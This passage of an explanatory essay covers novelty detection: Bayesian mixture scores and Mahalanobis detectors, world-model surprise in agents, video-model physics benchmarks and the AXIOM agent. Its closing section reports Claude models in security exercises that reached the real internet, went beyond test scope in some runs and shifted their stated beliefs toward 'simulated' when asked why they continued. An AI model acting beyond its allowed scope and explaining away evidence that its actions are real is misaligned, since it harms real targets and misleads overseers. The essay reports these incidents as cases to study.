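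The fit to a known class, p(x | class k), averages over the centres and spreads that its existing members make plausible, while the fit to a new class, p₀(x), averages over all those the prior allows. The concentration α sets how much probability goes to new classes, and p₀ determines how that probability is spread across possible inputs. The network trained on restaurant-process sequences, described earlier, learnt to approximate these odds from examples.

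Writing N̄ for the average class size, N/K, and taking logarithms gives:

log odds of a known class = C(x) − log(α/N̄)

where C(x) is the logarithm of the sum, over all known classes, of (N_k/N̄) × p(x | class k)/p₀(x). C(x) is a score for the input, and log(α/N̄) is a threshold that is the same for every input. If the score is below the threshold, the input is more likely to belong to a new class than to a known one.

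### The link to Mahalanobis distance

The relative Mahalanobis score, a standard detector that Jie Ren and colleagues introduced in 2021, is close to this score. It builds on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input is from the centre of a class in units of the spread within classes. For each class, it takes the input's squared distance from the centre of all the data, in units of the overall spread, and subtracts the squared Mahalanobis distance from the class centre. The score is the largest of these differences.

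Suppose each picture has a single feature with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 over all the data, while cats have an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. A picture at 12 is 2 standard deviations from the cat average and 1.2 from the overall average. Its relative score for cats is the difference between the squares of these distances, 1.44 − 4 = −2.56. Half of this, plus the natural log of 10 to adjust for the different widths of the bell curves, is 1.02. This is the log of the ratio between the two densities, so the picture's density is about 2.8 times as high under the cat curve as under the curve for all the data.

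Linderman and colleagues prove that half the relative score, with this correction, comes close to C(x) when the classes have the same spread and size, each has many members, and their centres are far apart compared with the spread within them. A gap of up to about log K can remain, because the relative score uses only the best-fitting class while C(x) adds up all of them. The gap is largest when every class fits about equally well. With 1,000 classes, it could then change the odds by a factor of 1,000.

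The correction is the same for every input, so leaving it out doesn't change their ranking, but computing a probability requires it.

Linderman and colleagues tested several mixtures on OpenOOD, a collection of benchmarks that pairs each familiar dataset with "near" sets of similar images and "far" sets of more distinct ones. The inputs were features from pretrained networks. The table gives AUROC in per cent:

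| Score | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet near | ImageNet far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 88.36 | 91.80 | 80.33 | 78.88 | 75.80 | 86.30 |
| Mahalanobis | 85.41 | 90.15 | 58.86 | 69.29 | 78.97 | 92.57 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.83 | 92.42 | 80.17 | 82.97 | 80.03 | 92.59 |
| Mixture, shared spread | 89.83 | 92.42 | 80.17 | 82.98 | 79.28 | 92.70 |
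| Mixture, separate spreads | 90.63 | 93.50 | 79.22 | 81.20 | 70.66 | 86.31 |
| Mixture, simplified separate spreads | 89.14 | 90.86 | 79.22 | 82.88 | 80.60 | 90.85 |
| Mixture, simplified and linked spreads | 88.30 | 90.70 | 78.05 | 79.29 | 80.98 | 90.72 |

The mixture with a shared spread matched the relative Mahalanobis score almost exactly on both CIFAR datasets, as the theorem predicts. Linderman and colleagues also found that ImageNet classes differ in spread by more than sampling error would explain, so they tried mixtures with a separate spread for each class. The full version did best on CIFAR-10 but badly on ImageNet, where it overfitted because it has to estimate how all 768 features vary together in every class.

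The simplified versions treat the features as varying independently within a class, and the last one also lets a class have a larger or smaller spread in all features at once. This last version gained about one point on the near ImageNet sets but lost nearly two on the far sets. Its accuracy at naming known classes was 76.5 per cent, compared with 80.4 for the relative score. On the near CIFAR-100 sets, plain confidence did slightly better than every mixture. The results support the Bayesian explanation of the relative Mahalanobis score more strongly than they support replacing the score.

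Simulations suggest that separate spreads are worth estimating when they differ widely between classes. In that case, with ten classes of 20 points each and two features, the mixtures did much better than the relative score. Their advantage over a simpler method, which estimates each spread from its own class alone, shrank as the number of points per class increased.

### Replacing the Dirichlet process with Pitman-Yor

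Linderman and colleagues use only the Dirichlet process. The Pitman-Yor version below is a derivation from the seating rule and not one of their results. Before the input arrives, the rule gives a known class the weight N_k − d and a new class the weight θ + dK. Bayes' rule multiplies these weights by the same fits as before:

odds of a known class = [(N₁ − d)p(x | class 1) + … + (N_K − d)p(x | class K)] / [(θ + dK) p₀(x)]

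The average weight of a known class is now N̄ − d, so the threshold becomes log[(θ + dK)/(N̄ − d)]. In the score, (N_k − d)/(N̄ − d) replaces N_k/N̄.

The number of known classes now also affects whether an input counts as new, and its effect grows with the data, as the earlier example of 300 types shows. An input is more likely than not to belong to a new class only if it fits a new class better than it fits the known classes on weighted average, and the required factor is the total weight of the known classes divided by the weight of a new class. After 1,000 observations, this factor is 5.3 under the Pitman-Yor process and 6.9 under the fitted Dirichlet process. After 100,000 observations, it is about 62 under Pitman-Yor and 690 under Dirichlet, if the number of types grows as each process predicts. A picture that fits a new class 200 times as well as the known ones would then count as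 new under Pitman-Yor but familiar under Dirichlet.

### The same score at two base rates

The base rate is the share of arriving inputs that belong to new classes. If a detector has 100 known classes of 100 pictures each, and a picture fits a new class 20 times as well as it fits the known classes on average, the picture's score C(x) is log(100/20), or 1.61.

| New-type probability before seeing the picture | α | Threshold | Score | Probability that the picture is of a new class | Verdict |
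|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1,765 | 2.87 | 1.61 | 0.78 | new |
| 0.0015 | 15 | −1.90 | 1.61 | 0.03 | known |

Both rows have the same picture and detector score. The two base rates are realistic, since the forecasts for the 300-type example ranged from 0.158 to 0.0014.

A low base rate also means that most alarms are false. Suppose a detector flags 40 per cent of new inputs and 5 per cent of familiar ones, roughly the rates Li and colleagues found for confidence on ImageNet. At a base rate of 0.15, 10,000 inputs produce 600 correct alarms and 425 false ones. At 0.0015, they produce 6 correct alarms and about 500 false ones.

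AUROC is the same at both rates. Fang, Li and colleagues note in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) that it doesn't depend on how often each kind of input arrives, because it compares one familiar input with one new input. The share of new inputs accepted at a fixed threshold doesn't depend on the base rate either. The designers of a benchmark set its base rate by choosing how many pictures of each kind to include. If they pool 10,000 familiar pictures with 10,000 new ones, the rate is 0.5, however often new inputs arrive in real use.

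The OpenOOD results therefore provide no evidence about α, because changing α changes the threshold but not the ranking of the pictures, which determines the AUROC. A detector could have an AUROC of 99 per cent even if its new-type probability were wrong by a factor of 100.

The training set is often no help in choosing α. CIFAR-10, for example, has ten classes of equal size because its compilers chose them that way. It has no singleton classes, so the Good-Turing estimate is zero, but that zero does not measure the chance of meeting an eleventh class. If the dataset had ten times as many pictures of the same ten classes, a Dirichlet process with a fixed α would make a new class about a tenth as probable, although the extra pictures would be no evidence about the number of other classes. Class counts are informative only if the pictures are an unselected sample from the source that the detector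 will face. A log of inputs from actual use, labelled by class, could supply such counts.

### What known classes alone can teach

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether any method could learn to detect new classes from examples of known ones. They required the method's error to approach the lowest achievable error as the training set grows, for every permitted combination of familiar data, new data and base rate.

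They prove that no method meets this standard in general if familiar and new inputs overlap. Suppose a tenth of the familiar inputs look exactly like a tenth of the new ones, and the rest are easy to tell apart. If new inputs make up a share π of the total, flagging the look-alikes as new causes errors on 0.1(1 − π) of all inputs, while accepting them as familiar causes errors on 0.1π. Flagging is therefore better only if π is above a half. The training data contain no new inputs, so a method can't learn π from them, and either choice will be the wrong one for some values of π.

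Fang and colleagues show that even without overlap, detectors based on fully connected networks can meet the standard only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Their 2024 paper proves similar impossibility results for AUROC. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so an unknown base rate can't be the only obstacle. The other is that new classes could lie anywhere the training data do not. Both papers also find restricted settings in which detection is learnable, and conclude that no single algorithm will work in every setting.

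Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, used a weaker standard of learnability. They let the amount of training data needed depend on the familiar distribution, whereas Fang and colleagues had required one amount to suffice for all familiar distributions. Even under the weaker standard, a lack of overlap between familiar and new inputs is not enough to make detection possible, but several further assumptions do make it possible.

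One such assumption is that new inputs always lie more than some known distance τ from familiar ones. A detector can then accept any input within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts a new input, and its false alarms become rarer as training examples fill the familiar region. A false alarm occurs when a familiar input has no training example within τ, so the leave-one-out method from the first section can estimate how often this happens. But examples of known classes can't confirm that inputs from new classes always lie more than τ away.

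### What the scores respond to

Li and colleagues argue that most detectors fail for a more basic reason: their scores measure something other than novelty. Confidence depends on how hard it is to choose between the known labels. Some ImageNet pictures show objects from several classes, so confidence is low even though the pictures are familiar. When Li and colleagues tried to separate these pictures from ones outside ImageNet's classes, the AUROC was only about 60 per cent. Conversely, confidence on pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of the classes, was indistinguishable from confidence on familiar pictures.

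Distances between features can also fail to reveal a new class, because training doesn't reward a network for learning features that its task doesn't need. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95 per cent accuracy. Dogs produced nearly the same features as cats, and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 54 per cent, barely better than guessing.

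To find out how much of the error came from the features themselves, they trained a simple classifier on features from both familiar and new pictures. Real detectors don't get to train on the new pictures. On pictures chosen to be close to ImageNet but outside its classes, the classifier's AUROC was still more than 5 points short of perfect, even with features from a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data. No score based on the same features could be expected to do much better.

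Much of the remaining error came from irrelevant features. Keeping only the most useful combinations of features raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average for four ImageNet models. But the combinations that worked best for one set of new pictures made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing which new classes to expect.

One way to detect new classes is to add an "anything else" class and train it on examples. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It classified bottles and cans as new, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. The choice of examples works like a base distribution because it determines where the network puts probability on new classes.

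Li and colleagues found that training a network to be uncertain about a broad set of outliers improved detection on most of the benchmarks they tried, but cut accuracy by more than 10 percentage points on altered pictures of known classes. A network that lowers its confidence whenever a picture looks odd will do so for a blurred cat as well as for a new animal.

They are also sceptical of Bayesian methods that measure uncertainty about a network's weights. With unlimited pictures of the known classes, this uncertainty would disappear, although new classes would still exist. In an experiment with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse as the training set grew.

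Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, show that Bayesian neural networks can improve out-of-distribution detection when training data are scarce. They trained networks on at most 5,000 handwritten digits and averaged the predictions of 500 networks drawn from the distribution over weights. With 5,000 digits, averaging raised the AUROC for detecting pictures of clothing from 79 to 94 per cent. The Bayesian networks also classified digits a little more accurately, so better classification may explain part of the gain.

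The gain was much smaller on 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, where both kinds of network started from pretrained weights. Averaging raised the AUROC for house numbers only from 90.8 to 91.1 per cent. A score that isolates uncertainty about the weights reached just 79 per cent, which supports Li and colleagues' doubts about that kind of uncertainty. The two papers are compatible, since one concerns small training sets and the other concerns what happens as training sets grow.

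Li and colleagues want detectors that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. A Dirichlet or Pitman-Yor mixture does this and also shows which assumptions the estimate depends on. But it relies on the features it is given, so if a cat and a dog have the same features, no choice of α or d will make it accept the cat and flag the dog.

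## World models and agents when the environment changes

An agent that plays a game or controls a robot has more information than a detector that judges single images. Its world model predicts each observation, so a change in the environment can cause a prediction error even when every object in view is familiar.

### Forecast, correction and surprise

DreamerV2 is an agent that learns a world model from images and then trains on experience simulated by that model. In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025) used the model to detect changes in the environment. At each step, the model produces two distributions over a latent code z, made up of 32 variables with 32 possible values each. The forecast, p(z | h), depends only on h, a summary of past images and actions. The corrected estimate, p(z | h, x), also depends on the new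 image x. The KL divergence of the corrected estimate from the forecast, called surprise, measures how much the image changed the estimate. Training penalises this divergence, so in a stable environment it shrinks as the forecasts improve.

Suppose one variable in the code records whether a door is open. The agent uses the right key, and the forecast gives "open" a probability of 0.95. If the door opens and the corrected estimate gives "open" 0.99, the surprise is 0.02 nats. If it stays shut and the corrected estimate gives "shut" 0.99, the surprise is 2.9 nats.

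This score can be computed only after the image arrives, and it doesn't show whether the 0.05 the model assigned to "shut" beforehand was right. Each jam produces 2.9 nats of surprise whether locks jam once in twenty tries, exactly as forecast, or half the time, which would make the forecast badly wrong.

A shut door is also a familiar outcome. The 32 variables allow about 10⁴⁸ codes, but none stands for "something new", so the forecast has no entry for a new kind of object. One could add up the forecast probabilities of all the codes that never occurred in training, but many of those codes would describe ordinary scenes with small differences. Zollicoffer and colleagues measure only the surprise.

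### A threshold that needs no tuning

An alarm needs a threshold, and tuning one takes some idea of the changes to expect. Zollicoffer and colleagues instead calculate a threshold for each image from the model itself. They blank out the history, written h₀, and obtain two more estimates, one from the image alone and one from nothing. The detector treats an image as normal if

KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)] ≤ KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀)] − KL[p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h₀, x)]

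The left side is the surprise. The right side is how much closer the estimate from the image alone is to the corrected estimate than an estimate made with no information. In the door example, suppose the estimate made with no information gives each state a probability of 0.5, and the estimate from the image alone gives the door's visible state 0.9. The right side is then 0.57 nats whether the door is open or shut. The surprise is only 0.02 nats when the door opens, but it is 2.9 nats when the door jams, which exceeds the right side and sets off the alarm.

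Some images are so strange that the estimate from the image alone is further from the corrected estimate than the estimate from nothing is. The right side is then negative. The surprise is never negative, so it always exceeds the right side, and the detector flags the image.

The rule works best where the past predicts the future well. If the picture showed only a fair coin, each toss would produce a surprise of 0.69 nats, and the right side of the inequality could never exceed 0.69, so the detector would flag nearly every toss. In a scene with more variables, the predictable ones add to the right side and leave room for some randomness. Zollicoffer and colleagues' theoretical guarantee assumes that the history predicts the code perfectly. They describe the inequality as a useful approximation and warn that it can fail without any novelty because of how KL divergence behaves.

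### Changing the game after training

They tested it in MiniGrid (small grid worlds), four Atari games, and DeepMind Control (simulated bodies that the agent watched through a camera). They trained an agent in the normal environment, then changed the environment and ran the agent for 300 episodes without retraining it.

They compared the inequality with two methods that need tuning. RIQN, an existing detector, uses five networks to predict features of the next observation and raises an alarm when errors accumulate. PP-Mare, a simpler method of their own, turns the forecast and the corrected estimate into pictures and compares the pixels. The table gives the average delay in steps between the first visible sign of the change and the alarm, followed by the AUROC of the underlying score, where 0.5 is guessing:

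| Change | Inequality | PP-Mare | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world: movements reversed | under 0.1; 0.99 | 0.1; 0.96 | 2.3; 0.89 |
| Freeway: cars invisible | under 0.1; 0.99 | 2.3; 0.99 | 2.9; 0.94 |
| Boxing: one arm disabled | 52.6; 0.71 | 22.5; 0.61 | 347.5; 0.51 |
| SeaQuest: gravity drifts upwards | 45.8; 0.95 | 24.1; 0.88 | 157.3; 0.39 |
| Cart and pole: much heavier pole | 49.2; 0.77 | 43.7; 0.52 | 5.8; 0.89 |
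| Four-legged robot: more joint damping | 112.9; 0.51 | 52.9; 0.42 | 103.0; 0.49 |

The inequality detected the most obvious changes immediately. Subtler changes to the mechanics often took tens of steps to detect, and for the robot's joints the score was no better than guessing. RIQN was much faster on the cart and pole, but its false alarm rate there was as high as 68 per cent.

The inequality's main advantage is its low false-alarm rate, which was at most 1 per cent in every unchanged environment. RIQN averaged 31 per cent in the Atari games, 28 per cent in DeepMind Control and 52 per cent in the grid world, while PP-Mare stayed at or below 4 per cent. Even 1 per cent may be too high in practice because, if the rate is per step, false alarms would halt an agent about once every hundred steps.

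The detection method depends on the kind of world model. On Freeway, a version for a transformer-based model took 3 to 13 steps to detect the change, with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.88. A diffusion model, which refines noise into the next image, has no latent code to compare, so Zollicoffer and colleagues used PP-Mare with it and got AUROCs of about 0.98.

These results don't show that DreamerV2 reserved too little probability for change. In training, the right key always opened the door, so a near-zero forecast for a jammed door was accurate. The researchers then introduced a change into every test episode, and nothing in the training data could have indicated how often changes would occur in testing.

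### Reconstructions and unexplored places

A decoder can turn the corrected estimate back into a picture. After the environment changed, these pictures no longer matched the real scene, even though the model received the current image as input. This happened when noise covered a simulated humanoid, when Freeway's cars became invisible and when lava appeared in a grid world. The model can represent a scene only with the codes it has learnt, so its next forecast starts from a wrong representation.

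Some changes could cause no surprise. If the encoder gave lava the same code as floor, the forecast and the corrected estimate would agree. The AUROC was 0.73 for lava and 0.94 for a door that no longer opened, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. How evenly the agent spread its probability over actions doesn't provide a substitute warning either, since Zollicoffer and colleagues found it was only weakly linked to surprise.

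The detector can also make the opposite error and flag things that were in the environment before it changed. One agent had learnt to walk through a door from left to right, so it rarely saw the door's far side. In a test where only contact with a disabled goal counted as novel, the detector was right 49 per cent of the time, partly because it flagged views that were possible but rare in training. Training the agent from both sides of the door raised this to 91 per cent.

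An agent's training data are a sample of the states its policy visits. A Good-Turing estimate from these data would describe the chance of reaching a new state if the agent kept behaving as before. That estimate could be far too low once something forced the agent off its usual route.

### Video models and the nearest familiar case

When a forecast fails, generated videos show what the model predicted instead, which a measure of surprise does not. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video models from scratch on data from a two-dimensional simulator, so they knew exactly what was in the training data. In the simplest task, a ball rolls at constant speed, and the first three frames are enough to work out that speed.

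For speeds in the training range, a model with 310 million parameters had an average velocity error of 0.012, close to the 0.010 error that comes from measuring the videos. For speeds and sizes outside the range, the error was 0.427. More data didn't reliably reduce this error. A medium-sized model had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 when trained on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos.

Kang and colleagues also trained a model on slow balls, with speeds of 1 to 1.25, and fast ones, with speeds of 3.75 to 4. Given a ball of medium speed, the model tended to generate one that slowed down or sped up until it resembled the training data. When the gap between the two ranges was narrower, the model got most of the speeds in between right.

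If we treat speed ranges as types, this model gave too little probability to a new type even after being given three frames of it. In another experiment, the model put probability on the wrong outcome. The training videos showed fast balls moving in both directions, and the test balls were slow. In the generated videos, some of the slow balls reversed direction mid-roll, which no ball in training had done. Kang and colleagues' explanation is that the nearest match for a slow ball was sometimes a fast ball going the other way.

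They also tested which features determine the nearest match. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model given a red square turned it into a red ball. In all 1,400 such tests, the model kept the colour and changed the shape. Colour had the most influence, followed by size, speed and shape.

The models did better on new combinations of familiar objects. In a more complex simulator, each scene contained four of eight kinds of object, and the test scenes used combinations absent from training. When training covered only 6 combinations, human judges found 67 per cent of the generated videos physically implausible. This fell to 18 per cent with 30 combinations and 10 per cent with 60, though the figure was 24 per cent for a smaller model trained on the same 60. The number of training videos grew along with the number of combinations, but Kang and colleagues think the variety of combinations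 matters more than the number of videos.

### Newer video benchmarks

Those models were small and trained on simple shapes. Video models have improved a lot since, as *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) notes, and researchers now test them on realistic scenes. Physics-IQ, a widely used benchmark, gives a model the start of a filmed experiment, such as a row of dominoes, and compares the model's continuation with what happened. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found unclear prompts or irrelevant movements in many of the tests and corrected 57.6 per cent of the samples. A score of 100 per cent on the corrected version means that the model's video matches the real film as closely as a second take of the same experiment does.

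*Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (July 2026) reports a score of 40.4 per cent for its model, LingBot-Video, and *StrucPhysVideo* (September 2026) reports 45.5 per cent for its own model, the highest of 17 scores. These scores measure physical accuracy but are weak evidence of how well a model handles novelty, because the benchmark doesn't control what is in a model's training data. It also compares each continuation with a single recording, so a plausible continuation that differs from the recording loses points.

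Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski (2026), in *CRONOS*, tested more directly whether forecasts remain accurate when circumstances change. They rendered falls, collisions and objects passing behind others, then varied the camera angle, the scene, the object or its colour. They scored each generated video against the closest of several valid outcomes. The best open model they tested passed every check on only 36 per cent of videos. Changing the camera angle substantially changed the quality of the videos, although the physics stayed the same.

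The 36 per cent understates how well the best models handle physics, since a video also fails if an object's appearance drifts or the background shifts. The two best models scored above 0.9 out of 1 on physical plausibility alone. Size didn't guarantee better results: given a short clip to continue, the 14-billion-parameter version of Cosmos 2.5 passed on 14 per cent of videos, while the 2-billion version passed on 23 per cent. Begiristain and colleagues connect this with Kang and colleagues' results, but it compares only two models.

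A single video, however plausible, can't show whether a model gives each outcome the right probability. *CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) generated 32 videos from the same starting frame for events with known odds, such as dice, roulette and a ball falling through rows of pegs. It tested six leading models on nine scenes, and most combinations of model and scene were clearly miscalibrated. The models concentrated on a few outcomes, and in the extreme case Veo 3.1 produced the same face of the die every time. With a fair die, a given face fails to appear in 32 throws only 0.3 per cent of the time.

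For that batch of dice videos, the Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next throw shows a new face would be zero, because no face appeared exactly once. But five-sixths of real throws would show a face missing from the batch. The estimate applies to the model's next video, and the model's throws here are very different from those of a real die.

The outcomes in *CaliBench* are all familiar, so the results suggest that the models produce too little variety but do not directly measure the probability they give to new types of outcome. Most of the models ran at their providers' default settings, so the sampler may account for some of the narrowing. The batches of 32 videos are also too small to test rare events. The green pocket in roulette has a 1 in 37 chance, so a perfect model would show no green in 42 per cent of batches that size.

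### Agents that report a change

Some agents give an explicit probability that the world has changed. *Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D* (Boult, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) describes one built for a three-dimensional version of the pole-balancing task, with balls moving around the cart. The agent tracks 64 quantities, including starting positions, speeds and errors in its own predictions.

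The agent first watches 3,000 normal episodes. For each quantity it measures, it fits a Weibull curve, a standard model of extreme values, to the 100 most extreme measurements. In a new episode, it uses these curves to convert each measurement into a probability that the measurement is abnormal. It then combines the probabilities, compares their distribution over the episode with that from normal episodes, and accumulates the evidence across episodes.

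One team designed the changes and another built the agent without knowing what they would be, which makes this a fairer test than most. In 180 runs with unfamiliar balls, or balls that moved in new ways, the agent detected every change and raised no false alarms. Detection took an average of about 4 episodes for unfamiliar balls and 9 for new movements. A version that assumed the measurements followed bell curves detected about three-quarters of the changes and raised false alarms in about a quarter of the runs. The measurements often had thicker tails, or hard limits such as walls.

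The agent missed almost all changes of two other kinds, which affected relations between objects and interactions between the balls. These changes didn't impair its balancing. Detecting changes didn't improve performance, because the agent had no way to adapt. When the balls moved in new ways, it kept the pole up only 47 per cent of the time.

The system's stated probability also differs from a forecast of novelty, because it is based on how unusual the measurements would be in the normal world and doesn't use a rate at which worlds change. Boult and colleagues scored detections and delays, but did not test whether 70 per cent of the worlds given a 70 per cent chance of having changed had actually changed.

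Detecting a change is harder when an agent must first work out the rules for itself. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) let people and AI models explore 43 small grid worlds with no set goal. One of the three tasks that followed was to report when an altered world first departed from the original rules. Across all three tasks, 517 people did substantially better than five frontier models of the time. Warrier and colleagues attribute the gap to how the models explored and updated their beliefs.

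### World models that grow

A model can also respond to a poor fit by adding a new component. Psychologists use this idea in latent-cause models of animal learning, including one that Samuel Gershman, David Blei and Yael Niv proposed in 2010. These models assume that each observation comes from a hidden cause and that the causes follow the restaurant rule, so a new cause is always possible.

Suppose an animal has heard a tone 20 times, each time followed by a shock, and all 20 trials belong to one cause. A model with a concentration of 1 gives the next trial a probability of 1/21, or about 5 per cent, of having a new cause. This time no shock follows. If every shock rate was equally likely at the start, this outcome has a probability of 1/22 under the old cause and 1/2 under a new one. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of a new cause to about 35 per cent. The model assigned a probability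 to novelty before the event and updated it afterwards, which a surprise score does not do.

*AXIOM* (2025) applies a related rule to video games. This agent has no neural network. It describes the screen with four mixture models, which group pixels into objects, objects into types, movements into simple patterns such as falling or bouncing, and situations by what tends to happen in them. All four grow in the same way:

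1. For each existing component, calculate how well it predicts the new observation y, as an average log density.
2. Set a threshold of log p₀(y) + log α, where p₀(y) is the density under an empty component and α controls how readily the model grows.
3. If the best component reaches the threshold, assign the observation to it. Otherwise create a new component, unless the model has reached its maximum number.

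As written, this rule ignores the size of each component, although *AXIOM* presents it as a version of the restaurant rule that always takes the most probable option. Suppose α is 0.1, an empty component gives an observation a density of 0.01, and the best existing component gives it 0.0005. The threshold is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so AXIOM creates a new component. Under the restaurant rule, if the existing component had 500 members, the observation would join it, because its weight would be 500 × 0.0005 = 0.25, against 0.001 for a new one. AXIOM's threshold for adding components therefore stays the same however long it has been playing, whereas the Dirichlet process becomes less likely to add them as data accumulate. That may help when a game changes late, but AXIOM only decides whether to add a component and never gives a probability that the next observation will need one.

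Every 500 frames, the agent also tries merging pairs of components in the model that groups situations. This lets it generalise from single events, such as losing points when a ball hits the bottom of the screen.

AXIOM and two neural agents, BBF and DreamerV3, played ten simple games for 10,000 steps each. AXIOM scored higher than both neural agents in six games, tied with the better of them in two, and did worse than both in two. In Hunt, it averaged 206 points, while the neural agents averaged 4 and 6. Without merging, its score there fell to 48.

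The researchers also changed every object's shape or colour after 5,000 steps. AXIOM coped with new shapes because it still recognised the objects. When colours changed, it created new object types and learned their behaviour from scratch, so its score dipped before recovering. AXIOM overestimated the novelty here, since a recoloured ball still behaves like the old one. It avoided the problem only when the researchers gave it advance information that colours might change and had it identify objects by shape.

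### Forecasting a change before it happens

The video models mostly gave too little probability to unfamiliar outcomes, while DreamerV2's detector and AXIOM sometimes treated familiar things as new. Neither result shows how much total probability a world model reserves for new types, because all these experiments score a model's response after something unfamiliar has appeared. A large surprise also doesn't show whether the model reserved too little probability for everything new or put that probability on the wrong things, as with the bird forecasts B and C.

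Researchers could use a game to measure the total probability a model gives to new kinds of object, just as the proposed Pitman-Yor test would measure the total that Snell and colleagues' network gives to new labels. A model like DreamerV2 would need an extra outcome for "none of the known kinds", like that network's spare label.

A test of rule changes would need many games in which the rules change at a known rate, because even a long game provides only one data point about how often changes happen if the rules change once.

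Where a model places the probability it reserves for novelty would need a separate score. If every earlier object fell when dropped, a good model should give a high probability to the next new kind falling too. A new component in AXIOM starts from the same broad prior whatever the agent has learnt about other objects. The hierarchical Pitman-Yor model of language instead uses its predictions for broader contexts as the prior for narrower ones, and a world model could similarly learn its prior for new objects from the kinds it has already seen.

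## Reports of deployed systems meeting unfamiliar situations

A report of a deployed system mishandling something new shows that the failure happens and what it looks like, but not how often it happens, because people rarely report when a system copes. For example, if a thousand self-driving cars met a strange road layout and three got stuck, the news would cover those three and leave out the rest.

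Searching a company's own records only partly solves this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents from security exercises. The prompts told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents. A second search, of about 481 million, found no others as serious. Only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed even possible signs of internet access, so dividing the seven runs involved in the incidents by 481 million would not give a failure rate.

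Calculating a failure rate requires knowing how many times the failure could have occurred. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives that number for a separate case, in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately left internet access on. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval about 11 to 35 per cent). This rate applies only to that model in those tests.

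### Dates after the training data end

Every language model in use encounters events later than its training data, and some have treated reports of those events as false. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot kept giving the year as 2022 in a conversation with a user. In November 2025, TechCrunch reported a similar exchange between Google's Gemini 3 and Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. The model's training data ended in 2024, and its replies disputed the current date. When Karpathy supplied news articles as proof, its replies labeled them fake. After he switched on the model's search tool, its replies accepted the date.

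The error makes sense given the training data. A collection of text that ends in December 2024 may mention November 2025, but only in forecasts, fiction and misprints. A model that relied on those frequencies would treat a news report from November 2025 as invented. In use, most mentions of such dates are real, because every conversation takes place after the data end. The training data and the conversations are therefore not exchangeable, but developers can foresee this difference and tell the model the date or let it search.

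Gemini 3 attributed the unfamiliar articles to a hoax, a familiar explanation, when the correct one was that time had passed. These two anecdotes don't show how common the error is in current models.

### Real surroundings taken for a simulation

Anthropic analysed three of its four incidents closely. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. In the other two, the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

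One internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was using a replica of the entire internet. It later recognised the mistake and stopped. When Anthropic reran parts of the transcript, the model usually continued without stopping, so the recovery may have been luck.

The other was Claude Mythos 5, which ran no systematic test. After finding real web domains, it described its surroundings as "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". Anthropic later showed each output the model had received to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model's written reasoning clearly treated the evidence as real for only 1 per cent of its actions, called it simulated for 72 per cent, and didn't address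 the question for 27 per cent.

The gap between 79 and 1 per cent is larger than the actual error. The prompt gave a good reason to expect a simulation, but the copies had not seen it. They were also answering a direct question, whereas the original model was only commenting as it worked.

The change in the model's answers during the run is a better test. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model had settled on its plan, up to about 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged that they might. By action 250 the share had dropped to about 15 per cent, and it later fell almost to zero, although signs of a real internet kept accumulating. It rose again to about 40 per cent after the system replaced the long transcript with a summary for the second time.

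The model's stated probabilities were also incoherent. It once put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent, then lowered the figure to 1 or 2 per cent or less when the questioner asked why it was going ahead. It had received no new information about the target. In 56 per cent of the cases where the model's answers had allowed for real harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, its answers changed to describe the environment as certainly simulated.

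A strong initial belief in a simulation doesn't by itself explain the error. Suppose the odds start at 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each independent piece of evidence is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Ten pieces bring the odds to about even, and twenty bring them to about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the real internet.

But a perfect replica of the internet would produce exactly the same evidence as the real one, so no evidence can count against it. If perfect replicas get 1 per cent of the initial probability of a simulation, they start out ten times as probable as the real internet and stay that way. If they get one millionth, the real internet eventually becomes about 1,000 times as probable as any simulation. The conclusion therefore depends on how the forecaster divides the same initial probability among kinds of simulation. Nobody has built a copy of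 the whole internet, so the smaller share is much more reasonable.

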